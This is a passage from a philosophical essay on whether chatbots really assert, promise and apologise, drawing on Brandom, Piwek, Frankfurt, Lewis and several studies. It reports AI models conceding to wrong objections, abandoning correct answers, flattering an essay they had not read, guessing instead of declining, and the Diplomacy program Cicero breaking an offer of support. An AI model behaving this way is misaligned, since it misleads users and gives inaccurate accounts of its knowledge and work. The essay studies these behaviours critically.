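| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better. This is probably partly because the answers they received did suit them better, while those in the other group matched people's preferences only by chance. But an answer could suit someone's taste and still be faulty, such as a lock that would arrive a week late. People let faulty answers through more often when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). When a person asks a question, it is usually good evidence that they are keeping track of what the other person says. In this experiment, the questions gave people that impression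 even though the answers did not meet the needs they had stated.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion by what it lets other people demand of the speaker. As Piwek describes the account, someone who says "It's raining" is committed to that statement and can't also say that it isn't raining. If anyone asks how they know, they owe a reason, such as the wet tiles. Brandom thinks this game of giving and asking for reasons is what enables language to represent the world at all. His account is attractive in the debate about chatbots because people can inspect consistency and reasons, but can't inspect Grice's layered intentions in the same way.

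Piwek holds that a speaker must not only care how others judge its contributions but also assess theirs in turn. Text generation, in his view, is only the production of strings to meet a specification. He calls it the "chatbot conceit" when designers present generated text as one side of a dialogue, so that it seems to come from a speaker. He ends with a question for researchers in the form of a sum:

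A + I = S

A is automatic text generation, S is speaking, and I stands for the missing ingredients.

In July 2024 Piwek ran a few small tests. ChatGPT correctly answered a puzzle that began "I do not have two apples" about three times out of five. When he challenged the result of a long multiplication, Google's Gemini always conceded, even when his objection was clearly wrong, and GPT-4o offered to recalculate after every challenge. He thought both reactions were suitable for a machine but nothing like those of a speaker who cares about their contribution to a conversation.

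GPT-4o's reaction deserves more credit. A careful person would also redo a long multiplication if someone doubted it, because an objection is evidence even when it comes without a reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is right 90% of the time, and that users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Then:

P(wrong | objection) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

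The answer is now more likely to be wrong than right, so it makes sense to check it before either abandoning or defending it. A test of commitment therefore has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, they either asked "Are you sure?" or said "You are wrong!", and they counted justified corrections separately from unjustified changes. Some models abandoned correct answers under pressure, while others kept them. The models' initial accuracy did not explain the difference.

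*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of challenge, including "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this". The study collected 32,340 replies from 14 models, from small ones with about seven billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. The paper cites a 2024 study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a plain "Are you sure?". The tasks were different, but always conceding, as Gemini did, is clearly no longer typical of leading models. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in these tests.

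Brandom's account requires speakers to give reasons for a claim as well as hold to it when challenged. Holding to it is not enough, since a recorded message also repeats the same claim whatever the listener says. When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of cases. This is often sensible, but it leaves someone else to justify the advice.

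Piwek's requirement to assess other people's contributions is harder for models to meet. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models respond when a user's message contains a false statement. Models object less often when the user asks for information than when the user asks them to check the statement. When they object, they tend to mix the correction with agreement, so a reader can miss it. They also object less to a falsehood that comes from a textbook than to one that comes from a friend. A person might do the same, and with good reason, unless they already knew the statement was false.

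A model's commitments end with the chat unless the software gives it a record of its other conversations, although the user may keep relying on those commitments for years. A chatbot can defend a claim against one user and assert the opposite to another a minute later. A person who did that would have to explain the contradiction if the two listeners compared what they had been told.

### Bullshit and guessing

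A speaker who cares how others assess a claim normally cares whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that lacks this concern, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that the term fits chatbots better than "hallucination", which suggests that a system normally perceives the world correctly and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, ChatGPT produces plausible text in the same way whether it is right or wrong.

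In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They concluded that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. It may also produce the hard kind if its design gives it something like aims, since its designers made it sound like someone trying to tell us things.

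One objection is that indifference is an attitude, so a system without attitudes can't be indifferent. A calculator has no concern for truth, yet nobody calls its sums bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could answer that engineers designed the calculator to give correct results and the chatbot to give plausible ones. But that answer depends on how developers train chatbots, and many now reward models for answers that pass an automatic check, so in mathematics and programming, at least, training selects partly for correctness. The charge of bullshit applies much better to ChatGPT's praise of an essay it hadn't retrieved than to a proof.

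The fact that one process produces both true and false answers also doesn't show much. A person uses the same memory whether they get a date right or wrong, and we call the error an honest mistake. But unlike a language model, an honest person who has only a vague idea of the date will usually admit it.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate varies widely among leading models.

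The measure leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model can have a better rate than another and still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Its rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 5 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. Another model answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Its rate is only 10%, though it gave one more wrong answer.

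Even so, leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so predicting tokens doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. A model that declines the right questions must also have some information about which of its answers are unreliable, or it would withhold good answers along with bad ones. This counts against describing all chatbot text as equally indifferent to truth.

The differences don't show that the models that rarely guess care about truth and the others don't. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and −c for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that its answer is right, a guess earns more than declining when:

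p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and not answering scores 0, a model that wants the highest expected score should always guess when c is 0. It should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if c is 1, and more than 80% sure if c is 4. Two models with the same knowledge and the same sense of their own reliability could therefore guess at very different rates because their developers chose different penalties. Students also guess more in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped caring about the truth.

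Frankfurt was writing about people, who repeat rumours, bluff in interviews and give directions to streets they have never heard of. They are still answerable for what they assert. If a man carelessly tells a stranger that the last train leaves at eleven, and it leaves at ten, she can fairly complain. Concern for truth therefore can't be a condition of every assertion, and a requirement like Piwek's has to apply to speakers in general, not to each thing they say. The man would probably be embarrassed and might check the timetable next time. A chatbot that gets the same complaint may apologise and correct itself, but whether it does better with the next traveller depends on whether its developers act on the mistake.

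### Promises and apologies

An assertion describes how things are, and it can be useful even if nobody takes responsibility for it. A promise gives the listener a claim on the speaker's future conduct, which the listener can enforce or waive, so it is useless unless someone is responsible for keeping it. When an ordinary chatbot writes "I'll check again tomorrow and let you know", the sentence has its usual meaning, but it is at best a bad promise because there may be no process that will run tomorrow.

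AI agents with memory and a scheduler are better able to keep promises. If an agent promises to check on Friday whether the landlord has replied, the software can store the task and start it on Friday. But even an alarm clock can run on schedule, without any commitment. The promise itself would make a difference only if the agent gave it weight when something more useful came up on Friday, and warned the tenant if it couldn't keep it. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, didn't give its offer of support that kind of weight when it later found a better move.

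In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens considers people who routinely receive promises, orders and job offers by email and can no longer be sure that a person wrote them. On most theories, these speech acts depend on the writer's intention or on the reader's recognition of it. Anyone who holds such a theory and doubts that models have intentions must either stop treating an email as a promise or an offer until they know a person wrote it, which would make much of office life impossible, or accept that a generated email can be a promise or an offer and give up the theory.

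Cousens prefers the second option and suggests that an utterance's force lies in how it changes the "conversational score". The term comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a ball game in which each move changes a running score of what the parties have accepted and may now do. A job offer changes the score by letting the recipient accept, whatever the sender had in mind. The drawback is that people, too, could make offers they never intended. This seems minor, since a manager who sends a drafted offer without reading it can hardly tell the new employee that no offer was made.

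Keeping score in a conversation, however, requires assigning each promise to someone, as each run in baseball is assigned to a team. A generated email commits the person who sends it, and the answers a chatbot gives customers on its own can commit the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website wrongly stated that travellers could claim a bereavement fare after their trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held the airline liable for a careless misstatement, so it did not have to decide what the chatbot intended or whether it had made a promise.

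Cousens's account can explain why generated words count as an offer or a promise, and the law can often settle who owes what, but neither makes the chatbot the one who promised. For the chatbot to have promised, the obligation would have to be its own, and it would need to have something to lose by failing to meet it.

Apologies are harder still, because they concern the past as well as the future. A full apology admits a fault, expresses regret and undertakes to do better. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested apologised in 33% of their replies to a challenge, and in 59% of those replies they kept the claim that the user had objected to. This can be coherent. A shopkeeper who says "I'm sorry, we're closed" isn't admitting a fault, and a model can be polite in the same way while insisting that London is the capital of the UK. But if it apologises for its mistake and then repeats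 the answer, it contradicts its own admission.

A company can admit the fault and pay for the damage, as it can with a false statement. It can also promise to do better, by retraining the model or correcting the information the model draws on. It can't feel regret on the chatbot's behalf, but people often apologise without much regret too, and the injured party may accept the apology if the behaviour changes. A user who reads "I'll be more careful next time" in a chat window has no assurance that the behaviour will change unless the system keeps a record of the mistake or someone at the company reads the complaint.
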